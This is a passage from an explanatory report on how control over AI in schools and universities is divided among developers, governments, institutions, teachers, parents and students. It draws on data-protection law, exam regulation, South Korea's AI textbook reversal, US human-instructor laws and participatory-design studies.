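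A 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice makes this rule harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had produced a score for a woman who was then refused a loan. The court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a company that scores university applicants could be making an automated decision even though an admissions officer signs the letters. But the case concerned credit, and courts might treat education differently.

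UK law has moved away from this rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets an organisation automate significant decisions in most cases if it tells the people affected about the decisions and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, such as health records. It counts a decision as solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in it.

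Exam boards in England face a stricter rule. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) says AI can't be the only means of awarding marks, because the regulations require human judgement. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person, and that the rule also covers work schools and colleges mark for Gateway's qualifications. Ofqual does allow computers to mark by fixed criteria that experts have set, since people have made the judgement in advance.

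Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 but said its regulatory approach remained the same, according to a notice reprinted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. Ofqual sees promise in using AI to check human marking and train new markers, which fits the second-marker arrangement. Its rules don't cover the marks universities give for their own degrees, so the universities in the three-university study could adopt AI marking without its approval.

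### When does a signature count as a decision?

Several of these rules depend on whether a person really took part in a decision. Under guidance from the European data protection authorities, the person's involvement must be more than a token gesture. They must have the authority and competence to change the result, and they must consider all the relevant data.

The 2020 grades show that people can take part in a grading process without deciding a student's grade. The UK's data protection regulator reported at the time that Ofqual maintained its model involved no automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff had taken part. People had supplied the rankings and approved the method. But after the model lowered a student's grade, nobody with the power to restore it looked at her work before results day, so no person had decided, in the ordinary sense of the word, that she should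 get the lower grade.

The same problem can go unnoticed in admissions. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants for 100 places, and staff carefully read the top 200 applications. Staff decide which of those 200 get in, but the ranking alone determines the outcome for the other 800, even if a dean signs every rejection letter. The university could have staff read a random sample of those 800 applications to check whether the ranking misses good applicants, but most of the 800 would still get only an automated decision.

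A reasonable test is whether the person looked at the student's work or circumstances, not just the AI's output, and could have changed the result without special permission. The algebra teacher would pass by spending ten minutes on the failing student's tests before agreeing with the proposed grade. A teacher who confirmed all 28 grades with one click would not pass, even if every grade was right. How often the teacher changes a grade is a poorer test, because even a careful reviewer would change very few if the software was accurate.

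### Review beforehand or appeal afterwards

A school could let students appeal their marks instead of having staff check every exam. Suppose AI marks 1,000 exams and gets 60 wrong, half too low and half too high. Spending five minutes checking each exam would take about 83 hours. If the checkers find half the errors and add none, they correct 30 marks.

If the school instead reviews a mark only when a student appeals, it might hear from ten of the 30 students with unfairly low marks and 40 students whose marks were right. At 20 minutes each, these 50 appeals would take about 17 hours and correct at most ten marks. Appeals take much less time, but they miss most of the unfairly low marks and all the marks that were too high. Few students would appeal against a mark in their favour, and many wouldn't notice the error. Orgill and colleagues cite an experiment in which wrongly marking answers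 as correct harmed learning because students were less likely to suspect a mistake.

Appeals also favour students who know the rules or have parents who will complain for them. They can come too late, as in 2020, when universities were filling places while students were still waiting to learn how to appeal.

However, an appeal can bring in information that no reviewer had. The student with 59% who has told nobody about her circumstances might explain them after she fails. For that to work, whoever hears the appeal must be able to consider new facts and should mark the work before seeing the AI's mark.

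They also need to know why the student got the mark. A human examiner can point to the missing step in a proof, but Ofqual warns that explanations of an AI's marks may be unreliable or unavailable. Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, said appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). Having a human re-mark the work avoids some of this difficulty because the new examiner can give their own reasons. But if AI marking led many more students to appeal, the exam board could lose much of the time it had saved.

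A failing grade or a rejected application can do enough harm to justify both human review beforehand and a right of appeal. An appeal alone is probably enough for a quiz that counts for 1% of the course grade. With early-warning flags, a student can't contest a flag she doesn't know about. If a counsellor tells her, she can explain her absences, but she may also conclude that the school expects her to fail. The counsellor would do better to ask about the absences and offer help, and to show her the score behind the flag if she wants to see it.

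## Who sets the balance today?

When a counsellor shows a student the score behind her at-risk flag, neither of them can change the formula or the cutoff. People outside the school chose both, and they also made many of the other choices that affect the algebra class. The people in the classroom choose among the options that remain.

### From the developer to the student

The table follows MATHia, as Carnegie Learning describes it, from the researchers who developed its method down to a student in the algebra class.

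| Who chooses | What they settle | What they leave to the people below |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | How to estimate mastery, and the 0.95 cutoff | The lessons and screens around the estimate |
| Company | The problems, the hints, the 25-problem limit and the five idle minutes | Whether to buy the product, and when to move a student by hand |
| District | Whether to buy it, and for which grades | How much class time it gets |
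| School | Two periods a week, and whether the work counts towards the grade | What happens during those periods |
| Teacher | Whom to help, and when to move a student to another topic | When to ask for a hint |
| Student | When to ask for a hint, and how hard to try | Nothing |

People near the top of the table affect far more students than people near the bottom. If the company changed a setting so that each of MATHia's 600,000 users worked one extra three-minute problem a year, students would spend a total of 30,000 more hours a year on the software. A teacher who moves one student ahead affects only that student, but knows her much better than the company does.

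Anyone lower down can also refuse the whole product. For example, the teacher can tell the class to close their laptops. But that is a clumsy way to object to one setting, since the class would lose the hints and the dashboard too.

With generative tutors, the company that trains the language model also helps set the balance. In Liu and colleagues' study, a teacher's ban on direct answers made them only somewhat rarer, so the model's training probably limits what a teacher's rule can do. If the developer replaced the model, the same prompt might work better or worse without anyone at the school changing anything.

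Governments and universities are also buying general-purpose chatbots for students. California State University launched its AI-Empower Initiative in 2025 to transform students' access to generative AI, according to *AB 2392* (2026), an analysis for state legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. South Korea's education ministry will give university students free access to paid AI services from March 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to provide free access to paid versions of generative AI services* (2026). These buyers influence which students can use the better models, but a subscription doesn't by itself let a lecturer decide how much of an answer the chatbot gives.

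### Who has a say in the design?

Teachers and students could have more influence if they helped design the software. The review by Alfredo and colleagues is the fullest count of how often they do. The reviewers searched four databases for peer-reviewed papers from January 2012 to November 2023. They found 1,167 papers after removing duplicates, read 272 in full and kept 108. A paper qualified if it reported an empirical study, aimed to design a data-based system for people in education, and involved some of those people. Of the studies, 53% concerned universities, 34% schools and 13% informal learning.

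The reviewers distinguished active from passive involvement. Involvement was active, for example, when teachers tested a dashboard several times and their comments led the researchers to redesign it, and passive when students only filled in a survey about a finished system. The table shows the share of all 108 studies in which each group took part and the share in which it influenced the design.

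| Group | Took part | Influenced the design |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 71% | 19% |
| Teachers | 59% | 39% |
| Subject experts | 17% | 14% |
| Administrators | 8% | 5% |
| Educational designers | 4% | 4% |

When teachers took part, they influenced the design about two-thirds of the time, compared with about a quarter for students. In one project, researchers consulted teachers about a system for students without involving any students. Alfredo and colleagues suggest that students tend to join a project once or occasionally, while the same teachers may stay from beginning to end. Privacy rules and students' narrower knowledge may also discourage researchers from consulting them.

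Only 18% of the studies involved people in planning, when a team can still decide not to automate something. More studies involved them in exploring needs (53%), early prototypes (51%) and evaluation (56%), but only 9% did so in launch and monitoring. (One study could cover several phases.) Evaluation was the only phase in which passive involvement (31%) was more common than active involvement (25%). In many projects, people therefore first saw a working system when their opinions were least likely to change it.

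Topali, Ortega-Arranz and colleagues (2024) reviewed 47 empirical studies of human-centred learning analytics and AI. More than two-thirds involved teachers, students or others in designing the system, but fewer involved them in generating ideas or building prototypes. Most reported no evaluation, whereas evaluation was the most common phase in the larger review. The two teams may have selected different kinds of papers or counted different things as evaluation. Both found little evidence about what happens once a system is in regular use, and Topali and colleagues call for research on whether involving people increases satisfaction and adoption.

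Both reviews mostly cover research from before generative tutors became common. The newer review by Cukurova and colleagues covers generative tools, but it classifies how teachers and AI work together rather than who designed the tools.

### Do most systems give people control?

Alfredo and colleagues also placed each system in one of the four quadrants of human control and automation. The table shows the share of all the studies that fell in each quadrant.

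| Human control and automation | All systems | People influenced the design | People only took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 47% | 28% | 19% |
| High control, low automation | 32% | 13% | 19% |
| Low control, high automation | 10% | 4% | 6% |
| Both low | 12% | 6% | 6% |

Alfredo and colleagues found that 79% of the systems they reviewed gave people a high degree of control, and they conclude that most human-centred systems are already designed to empower their users. That may be true of the systems in their review, but it would be a mistake to expect the same of the software in an ordinary school.

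The sample favoured systems that give people control. The search required terms such as "human-centred", "co-design" or "participatory design", and the reviewers excluded papers that only tried to improve an algorithm. Researchers who invite teachers to help design a system are probably more likely to let them reject its recommendations. Suppose developers built 1,000 systems, 200 of them with help from users. If 79% of those 200 systems gave people high control, but only 30% of the other 800 did, the share for all 1,000 would be about 40%.

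The ratings of control were also the reviewers' judgements, based on what each paper reported. The reviewers measured their agreement on which papers to include and found it substantial, but they gave no such figure for the quadrants, and some of the ratings are debatable. For example, they describe students playing learning games as having full control, but a student may choose every move in a game and still have no say over how hard it is or what it records about her.

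The ratings also depend on whose control is counted. Alfredo and colleagues acknowledge that teachers may often have more control than students in intelligent tutoring systems.

Most importantly, many of the systems were designs or prototypes. A prototype that five teachers tried for two lessons counts as much in the percentages as a product with 600,000 users. Since only 9% of the studies reached launch and monitoring, the review can't show how many of the controls remained in finished products, or whether busy teachers used them.

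However, the selection of papers makes the finding about students more convincing, because even in research that set out to involve people, students influenced the design in only 19% of studies. The share is probably lower in published research as a whole, although some companies may consult students without publishing about it.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea's government tried to make most of the choices for the whole country at once. In January 2023, the education ministry announced that schools would start using AI digital textbooks in 2025. Private publishers would develop the software, which was supposed to analyse each student's level and pace, tailor lessons and give teachers the resulting data. The ministry planned to start with subjects such as mathematics and English and add most others by 2028, according to Herald Business' *Publishers sue state over AI textbook reversal*.

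The national auditor later examined how the ministry had done this. Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection* summarises the results, published in December 2025. The ministry had made its decision in seven internal meetings. It then held 22 forums, workshops and other meetings, but did not ask students, parents or teachers whether or when to introduce the textbooks, or whether to make them compulsory. It also ran no pilot. Publishers had to start work before they received key technical standards, and then had to redesign their systems.

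Feedback changed some details. World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025) describes how the ministry held back the textbooks for Korean and home economics and delayed those for social studies and science until 2027. The ministry also budgeted $760 million over three years to train teachers, which the Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations welcomed. People outside the ministry therefore had some influence over how it introduced the textbooks, but hardly any over the decision to introduce them.

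In October 2023, the ministry told publishers that every school would have to adopt the textbooks. As opposition grew in the National Assembly, it decided in January 2025 to let each school choose for that year. By mid-February, 2,027 of the country's 11,785 schools (17%) had completed the process, including approval by a school committee, according to Asia Business Daily's *Less than Half a Month Before School Starts, 17% of Schools Nationwide*. The share later rose to around 30%.

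Adoption varied widely by region. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education* reports that 98% of schools in conservative Daegu used the textbooks for at least one subject, compared with 8% in more liberal Sejong. The conservative president Yoon Suk Yeol, whose government launched the project, had won 75% of the vote in Daegu. Differences in schools' need for the software are unlikely to explain such a large gap, and regional politics probably mattered more than what individual teachers thought of it.

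Few students used the textbooks, even in schools that had adopted them. From March to May 2025, an average of 8.1% of students in these schools used them on more than ten days, and 60% never logged in. The auditor also surveyed 513 teachers of English and mathematics, and 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had stopped. The most common reason they gave was that the software was just a digital version of the paper textbook, with little added benefit.

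The ministry could at first require schools to adopt the software, but teachers largely determined whether students used it. Some teachers may have had little choice, though. Scroll.in reported that one student said technical problems had delayed all of the class's lessons and that the textbooks weren't tailored to the student's level. The auditor's figures measure use, not learning, so they can't show whether the few regular users benefited.

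On 4 August 2025, after Yoon's removal from office, the National Assembly took away the software's status as a textbook. Choi (2025), in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, explains that the new law limits the definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books. An acting president had vetoed an earlier version of the law. Schools could still choose the software as optional material, but government funding for subscriptions ended, and Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* reported that the share of schools using it might fall to 2% or 3%. One computer science teacher told Choi that it was now almost impossible to use the textbooks in class. A principal who wanted to keep the software still had formal control over the decision but might not have the money to pay for it.

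Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea* reports a smaller decline, from 37% of schools to under 20%. It also mentions lawsuits by teachers' unions and parents' groups over data privacy, screen time and the lack of consultation.

Supporters saw the vote as a necessary pause in a rushed project, while critics thought it wasted large investments (Yoo, 2025, *Why halting South Korea's AI textbook project matters*). The government had spent 1.41 trillion won on preparations, and publishers say they invested another 800 billion because the government had promised that schools would use the product. In June 2026, more than ten publishers sued the ministry for about 200 billion won ($129 million). They had already filed a constitutional complaint, but they don't expect a ruling on it for at least two years.

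The reversal has also affected which products companies will develop next. In the first nine months of 2026, the publisher Visang cut research spending by 37% from a year earlier and i-Scream Media cut it by 66%, even though sales and profits rose at both companies. 박 (2026) reports these figures in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*, an article in a South Korean technology newspaper. Schools may have more freedom to choose AI software than in 2024 but fewer Korean products to choose from.

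### Laws that require a human instructor

Some American states have regulated who may teach a course rather than which software it uses. A 2024 California law requires the instructor of record for a community college course, the person officially responsible for it, to be a qualified human. State legislators approved the law unanimously, according to Inside Higher Ed.

*California 2023 AB2370 Amended*, an earlier and much stricter draft from the California Legislature, would have prohibited colleges from using AI to replace faculty in teaching students and interacting with them regularly. Colleges could have used AI only as a "peripheral tool" to support faculty with work such as course development, assessment and tutoring. The bill that passed dropped this limit and does not address AI grading or tutoring, according to Government Technology's *CA to Bar Community Colleges from Replacing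 Profs With AI*.

Illinois followed in August 2025 with a slightly different rule for its community colleges. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201* requires a qualified person to teach each course and bars colleges from using AI "as the sole source of instruction" in place of a faculty member. The bill's sponsor wanted to protect both teachers' jobs and the quality of education. An opponent, State Representative Paul Jacobs, called the bill too vague to work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker says*.

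California extended its rule to California State University, the country's largest public four-year university, in August 2026. The new law requires instructors of record and faculty employees to be people (CalMatters, *SB 928*, 2026). It passed its final Assembly vote 74 to 0. Its text explicitly allows employees to use AI tools in their work with students (GovBuddy, *SB 928*, 2026).

These laws settle who holds the position but not how much of the teaching that person does. Suppose a college has 200 algebra students in five classes, each with its own instructor. It could put them all in one course with a single instructor of record and have AI write the lessons, answer questions and propose the marks. California's rule would apparently allow this, although four of the five instructors would be gone. In Illinois the AI could not be the only source of instruction, but a weekly lecture by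 the instructor might be enough to comply. So Jacobs's objection seems fair.

The laws guarantee that each course has a human instructor to whom students can complain, but an instructor with 200 students may have little time to look into complaints. Answering one ten-minute question from each student every week would take about 33 hours a week.

### What unions are trying to secure

The California Faculty Association, the union for the university's professors, co-sponsored the 2026 law. Its aim was mostly preventive. Zinshteyn (2026), in *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them*, found few examples of the university trying to replace faculty with generative AI. The union was also contesting the university's use of AI tools at the time.

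A law about who can be an instructor is relatively easy to pass because it requires little change from a university that doesn't plan to replace anyone. The harder questions affect budgets and daily work, so unions would have to settle them with employers. An agreement could cap the number of students per instructor when a course uses an AI tutor, which would prevent the 200-student course that the instructor laws apparently allow. It could also give instructors the right to reject a proposed mark without justifying it, or require the university to consult them before it buys a new system.

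Agreements like these would mostly protect teachers' control, because unions represent teachers. Students may benefit too, for instance from smaller classes. But a teacher's right to reject an AI system's marks would not give students any right to question the marks the teacher gives.

### School policies and the choices that remain

Many schools have no written rules for students' use of AI. In a June 2026 NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 American schoolteachers, only a third said their school had a formal policy on it, as Menard (2026) notes in *Schools Should Judge AI by What Students Can Explain Without It*. The poll measures what teachers know, so it would miss policies they hadn't heard of. It also covers only students' use of AI, and a school with strict rules on chatbots for homework could have none on whether a teacher may accept 28 proposed grades with one click.

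Without a school policy, individual teachers have to decide. Faculty Focus' *Still the Teacher* suggests that college instructors list in the syllabus which AI tools students may use, for what purposes and under what conditions. This lets instructors fit the rules to their courses, but students may have to follow different rules in each course.

Having a policy doesn't necessarily give teachers more control. For *An AI Policy Isn't a Playbook* (2026), Tench, Weinstein and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 American teachers and principals and interviewed 12 educators and 31 young people aged 15 to 19. Some educators felt that their school's policy limited them, whether it encouraged or restricted AI. Among those surveyed who had faced a dilemma involving AI, 74% of teachers and 69% of principals described one related to cheating. A school that writes its policy mainly to prevent cheating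 may overlook the decisions its own software makes about students.

Students are at the end of the chain, and some of those Tench and colleagues interviewed felt they had to use AI to keep up. One had never intended to cheat but now felt forced to. A school may let students work without AI, but they may feel they have little choice if their classmates get better marks by using it.

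## Who should set the balance?

Students have less say over classroom software than anyone else, but that alone doesn't show they should have more. Teachers, parents, schools, governments and developers also have reasonable claims to set the balance, and the strength of each claim may depend on the decision being made.

### Teachers and students

The case for letting teachers set the balance is that they know things about a class that aren't available to software or a distant official, and they have to answer for what happens in it. If it is unfair to blame people for decisions they couldn't change, teachers should be able to change what the software does in their lessons.

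One objection is that teachers have their own interests. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026), a campaign toolkit from a union of 117,000 educators, lists job security and professional autonomy among the things the union wants to protect. A teacher might reject software that threatens jobs even if students would learn more with it. Teachers can reply that everyone who wants a say has interests, and that few of the others have to face the students affected. A more serious limit is that a teacher's expertise covers one classroom. The algebra teacher can tell that a student is upset, but not whether the state's early-warning formula raises too many false alarms about one group.

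Students bear most of the effects of how the balance is set. They spend the hours, supply the data and get the grades, and people generally deserve a say in decisions that affect them so much. The best objection is that being affected by a decision doesn't make someone good at making it, as the chess students with the help button showed.

Giving students a say is different from giving them the final decision, and they are more competent to make some decisions than others. A 14-year-old may not know which equation would teach her the most, but she knows better than anyone whether a public ranking would humiliate her. Students who help design a system may also graduate before it reaches a classroom, so they are partly speaking for younger students who may want something else.

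### Parents and schools

Parents are responsible for their children's welfare, and young children can't give informed consent, so schools seem to need parents' agreement before exposing children to a new risk. In *A growing movement wants AI out of schools*, Walker (2026) reports that parents accuse schools of experimenting on children with unproven technology.

The main objection to letting parents set the balance is practical, because the families of 28 algebra students may want 28 different things, while some decisions, such as when to start a new unit, apply to the whole class. Parents have a strong claim to refuse something for their own child, such as a chatbot account, if the class can carry on without that child taking part, but a much weaker claim to decide for other people's children. Parents and children can also disagree. Students told Nagashima and colleagues that they worried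 about their parents seeing their learning data.

A school or university signs the contract, holds the data and may have to pay if something goes wrong. Whoever is legally liable should be able to control the risk, which is a good reason to let the institution choose the product. However, liability also encourages institutions to make decisions that merely look safe in court, such as making teachers sign marks they had no time to check. Lawmakers can reduce this incentive by requiring schools to show that teachers actually checked the marks.

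But they can't make institutions choose well. Los Angeles launched its own AI platform for students, Ed, in March 2024, and it later failed, as Blume notes in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (2026).

### Governments and developers

Voters can remove an elected government, and its rules can apply to every student. Without common rules, a student's right to question a grade proposed by AI could depend on her school. The strongest objection to political control is that it can be erratic, as it was with South Korea's AI textbooks.

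The two largest American school districts have changed course twice on generative AI. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, reports that Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York City blocked it a month later. By May 2023, New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it, and that August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. In September 2026, both districts restricted students' use of generative AI again. According to the Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy*, a model policy that campaigners offer to school districts, the new restrictions followed local advocacy.

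Supporters of elected control can fairly reply that reversals let voters correct mistakes. But most school students can't vote, and a later reversal doesn't give them back the years they spent in school under the mistaken policy.

Developers and researchers know how the software works, and they can test a setting on thousands of students, while a teacher can test it on only 28. Somebody also has to choose the default settings. These are good reasons to let developers and researchers work out what a mastery cutoff of 0.95 does. The case is weaker for letting them decide whether it is worse to hold back a student who is ready than to advance one who isn't, because that depends on values as well as data.

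Companies also profit from their products. The Parabola Center quotes an internal Google presentation about schools: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." Independent researchers don't have this conflict of interest, but they aren't accountable to students either.

### How far the claimants disagree

These competing claims matter because people want different things. The Massachusetts Teachers Association wants AI kept out of public education until people fully understand its risks. In April 2026, more than 250 experts and organisations called for a five-year pause on generative AI for students up to the end of high school. Yet some students feel they need AI to keep up with their classmates.

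Teachers disagree with one another too. The research partnership EdTech Hub surveyed more than 800 teachers in 29 low- and middle-income countries. It found that 82% already used AI, although only 45% had reliable electricity, internet and devices at school (Burgess, 2026, *Teachers-in-the-Lead*). Teachers who answer a survey about AI may be more interested in it than other teachers, but many clearly don't want to wait to use it.

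For some parents, the division of control between people and AI isn't the main issue. Klein (2026) reports in *Banning AI Alone Won't Snuff Out the 'TechLash,' Parent Advocates Say* that parent advocates welcome AI bans but also want limits on screen time and on platforms such as YouTube. Even a tutoring system that teachers and students fully controlled would add to the screen time these parents want to limit.

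### What German students and teachers wanted

Nagashima and colleagues compared the views of 16 German school students, aged 14 on average, with those of 15 teachers who had no known connection to the students. Few German classrooms used AI learning systems, so the researchers used speed dating, a design method in which people react to a series of imagined futures.

Each participant saw eight storyboards. For each of the four areas of student control (content, help, data and working with classmates), one storyboard gave the student full control and another gave it to the AI. Participants first guessed how the story would end and then saw a good ending and a bad one. In one story, the AI puts a student in a group she doesn't like. She either finds that the group works well or learns that the teacher can't change it.

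The researchers sorted the comments into 438 narrow themes. They then found 55 pairs in which a teachers' theme matched or contradicted a students' theme. They dropped student themes that had no counterpart among the teachers' themes, so the comparison may leave out concerns that only students had.

Both groups thought AI could misjudge what a student knows and couldn't detect friendships or moods. Both worried about constant monitoring. They agreed that students should have some choice of tasks, that some students would pick easy ones, and that a teacher should step in when this happened.

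Many teachers expected students to trust AI over their teachers, partly because students might suspect a teacher of forming groups to separate troublemakers. But students said they trusted their teachers more, because teachers knew them better. A teacher who underestimates this trust might offer less help than students want. The interviews can't show whose advice students would follow, though, since people sometimes follow advice from a source they say they distrust.

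The disagreement about data was sharper. Students wanted to decide who saw their data, although they were willing to share it with their own teachers. Teachers wanted access to every student's data, and one expected low-performing students to be the ones who refused. Another asked, "To what extent is teaching and learning a democratic process?" A third thought a student might feel less pressure if he didn't know the system would alert his teacher. That may be true, but he then couldn't object to the alert.

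In group work, students mostly cared about getting on with their partners. Teachers also worried that some students would leave the work to others, and that the class would talk less because everyone was looking at a screen.

Better information might correct a teacher's mistaken belief about whom students trust, but it probably wouldn't resolve the dispute over data, because teachers are responsible for students' progress and students are the ones being watched.

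### Who should choose a student's partner?

*Balancing Teacher and Student Agency* looks more closely at one activity, pairing students during a mathematics lesson. The study involved 17 teachers and 13 students. Two teachers and three students helped come up with ideas, and the other 15 teachers and ten students ranked 34 ideas in one-hour video sessions. Half of these ideas came from participants and half from the researchers.

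Students and teachers both preferred a "ready" button for deciding when pairs should start. A student presses it, and the teacher sees this and starts the collaboration. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), the button's average rank was 1.2 among students and 1.7 among teachers. Students ranked starting without the teacher last, at 4.4.

The next table shows the average ranks for seven ways of choosing partners and roles, where 1 is best and 7 worst.

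| Who chooses | Students | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher, using information on skills and past collaboration | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Students name three partners, and the teacher picks one | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| The teacher names three partners, and the student picks one | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| The teacher and students take turns from one class to the next | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| The teacher assigns the partner, and the student picks a role | 4.5 | 2.2 |
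| Students can reject a partner | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Students choose without the teacher | 5.4 | 4.1 |

Students ranked choosing their own partners last. One feared that students would pick friends and never do the work. Teachers preferred to assign partners but let students choose whether to solve the problems or help their partner solve them.

The teachers' averages should be read with some caution because they add up to only about 24. If every teacher had ranked all seven options, they would add up to 28, as the students' averages do, so some teachers probably tied options or skipped them. The students also agreed only weakly with one another. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their agreement was 0.28 on partners and 0.55 on timing.

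The students' ranking is surprising because earlier studies found that students wanted more control over whom they worked with. One of these was the classroom trial in which students, teachers and a simulated AI each chose pairs. The students in that trial had worked in the pairs, while those in the newer study only imagined doing so.

The wording may also have affected the results. The option to let teachers choose mentioned the useful information they would have, while the option to let students choose mentioned only that they would do so without teachers. Students can also want more influence without sole control. Their second choice was to name three partners and let the teacher pick one.

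Ten students can't show what most students want. The average and spread of the rankings for the "ready" button imply that eight of the ten put it first and two put it second. The researchers recruited people through personal contacts and social media, so the sample wasn't random. Even if it had been, the share of all students who would put the button first could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

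Small studies like these are better for learning people's reasons than for counting supporters. The worry about friends who never do the work is worth planning for even if only a few students share it. Neither study tested what students would learn under the arrangements they preferred. In a real lesson, a student might press "ready" mainly to escape a hard problem.

### Should students help draw the line?

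Alfredo and colleagues recommend involving users, especially students, in setting the balance. They argue that the technology affects students' learning most, that designers who work alone may build in their own assumptions, and that having a say gives people a sense of ownership. The disagreements in the German study support at least part of this argument, because they show that teachers can't simply speak for students.

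However, the review counted how often people took part and did not test whether their involvement led to better systems, so it gives little evidence that involving students improves learning. Such evidence is needed to claim that their involvement makes software more effective, though not for the moral argument that students deserve a say.

The recommendation also does not cover what to do when students and teachers disagree about the balance. Involving them does not guarantee frank criticism either. In one project in the review, teachers were less critical of a system than the researchers had expected, and students might be even more reluctant to criticise adults' work.

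### Co-design and storyboards

In co-design, the future users of a system help to create it. Burgess describes three projects in which teachers in Pakistan, Rwanda and Tanzania helped to shape AI tools over four months. The Pakistani developers had assumed that most teachers taught one grade at a time. They spent a month in schools before building anything and found teachers handling up to five grades in one room, so they designed their lesson-planning chatbot for such classes.

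In Rwanda, where English is the official language of instruction, teachers mostly used a planning chatbot to get help with their English. When they found its American accent hard to relate to, the developers recorded one of the teachers and used that teacher's voice instead.

A survey about a finished product probably would not have led to such changes. But the projects did not establish any effect on students' learning, and teachers could change only what the developers controlled. For example, Tanzanian policy requires lesson plans on paper, so teachers who wrote plans with AI had to copy them out by hand. Burgess warns that co-design may become a one-off exercise unless local institutions can own and maintain the tools.

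A speed-dating session takes about an hour and lets people react to systems that don't exist yet, but they mostly react to futures that somebody else has imagined. *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* recorded when each idea came up, to separate educators' own concerns from their reactions to the researchers' example. Another remedy is to let people try the technology first. In *Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students* (2026), students solved mathematics problems in groups with and without an AI member before designing one themselves.

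Both methods can turn into tokenism, in which an organisation consults people and then does what it had already planned. *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), a paper on students' recommendations for AI policy in a university design class, notes that many projects consult people without giving them power. A school could make this harder to hide by publishing what people asked for, what it changed and why it refused the rest.

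Participation also takes time. A teacher who attends a one-hour design meeting every week gives up 36 hours over a school year. Both preference studies paid teachers more than students. For sessions of the same length, the German teachers got €40 and the students €12, while the pairing study gave teachers $30 and students $15. Teachers may earn more per hour elsewhere, but researchers who want students to take part as equals could start by paying them the same as teachers.

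Some people also speak up more than others. The older German students generally said more than the younger ones. A student may hesitate to criticise software her teacher likes, especially if the teacher grades her. Nagashima and colleagues suggest letting students comment anonymously.

They advise against giving school students the same responsibility as teachers, because students are still learning to judge their own needs. Instead, teachers could start by discussing a single feature with students and hold similar discussions during the year. That seems sensible, though students' competence also depends on the question. Few 14-year-olds could choose between two statistical models, but most could say whether a partner should see how many errors they had made.

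### Deliberation, pilots and bargaining

In deliberation, people hear one another's reasons before they decide. *Participatory, not Punitive* describes PolicyCraft, a tool that helps people without technical knowledge take part by building the discussion around concrete cases. The algebra class might discuss a student whom the software marked idle while she was working on paper. The teacher might learn that the alert embarrasses students, and students might learn that it helps the teacher find classmates too shy to ask for help. But whoever picks the cases strongly influences the discussion, and confident speakers can still dominate it.

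A pilot shows what people do with a system as well as what they say about it. It can settle a dispute only if somebody has the power to stop it. Before the pilot starts, the school should write down who that is and what evidence would be enough to stop it, because stopping gets harder once the school has paid for licences and training.

Even a well-run pilot can miss rare harms. Suppose a program seriously misjudges 2% of students, and a school tries it in four classes of 28. The chance that it would misjudge none of those 112 students is about one in ten.

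Bargaining gives teachers more power than consultation does, because an employer has to keep the agreement it signs. The Massachusetts toolkit includes sample requests for information, a sample demand to bargain, and contract language for several kinds of school and university staff. Students and parents take no part in these negotiations. Parents may have more influence with local school committees, for which the toolkit offers draft resolutions, including one for a moratorium on AI tools that students use directly.

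### Dividing authority by level

Each claim is strongest for a different kind of decision, so schools don't have to give one party all the authority. The table shows one way to divide it.

| Who decides | What they settle | In the algebra class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | Limits that apply to every school | No company may sell students' answers, and a person decides who fails | Legitimacy and equal treatment |
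| School or district | Which systems to use within those limits | It buys a tutoring system only if teachers can change the alerts | Legal liability |
| Teacher | How the class uses the system | The teacher turns off the idle alert on days when students work on paper | Knowledge of the class, and responsibility for it |
| Student | Choices within those settings, and whether to contest a result | She presses "ready", picks a role and disputes a mastery estimate | She bears the effects |

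Parents would act mainly through public bodies and by giving or refusing consent for their own children. Developers would supply default settings and evidence about what those settings do.

This division deals fairly well with the German dispute over data. A public body could stop schools from showing a student's errors to classmates. The teacher could still see who needs help, and the student could see what the teacher sees and explain it. The student wouldn't get full control over her data, and the teacher would have to give up secret alerts. The division also fits the pairing study, in which both groups liked a button that students press and teachers act on.

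The 0.95 mastery cutoff is a harder case because someone else must be able to change it if developers only supply defaults. The school could insist on a contract that lets teachers adjust the cutoff within a tested range and requires the company to warn them before changing the underlying model.

Public limits can also be so broad that they leave little for lower levels to decide. New York's moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total, as Klein reports in *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (2026). A teacher of these students can't choose to use a generative tutor with them, even if she knows them well and thinks it would help.

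The Parabola Center proposes that districts admit an AI product once independent evidence shows that it meets strict standards for safety, privacy and effectiveness. Schools and teachers could then choose among the admitted products, but someone has to gather the evidence, some of it from students. Ross (2026) reports in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future* that New York still allows tightly controlled pilots in high schools. Those pilots may show how a tutor works for 16-year-olds but will reveal much less about eight-year-olds. Ross also points out that schools can't control which chatbots students use at home.

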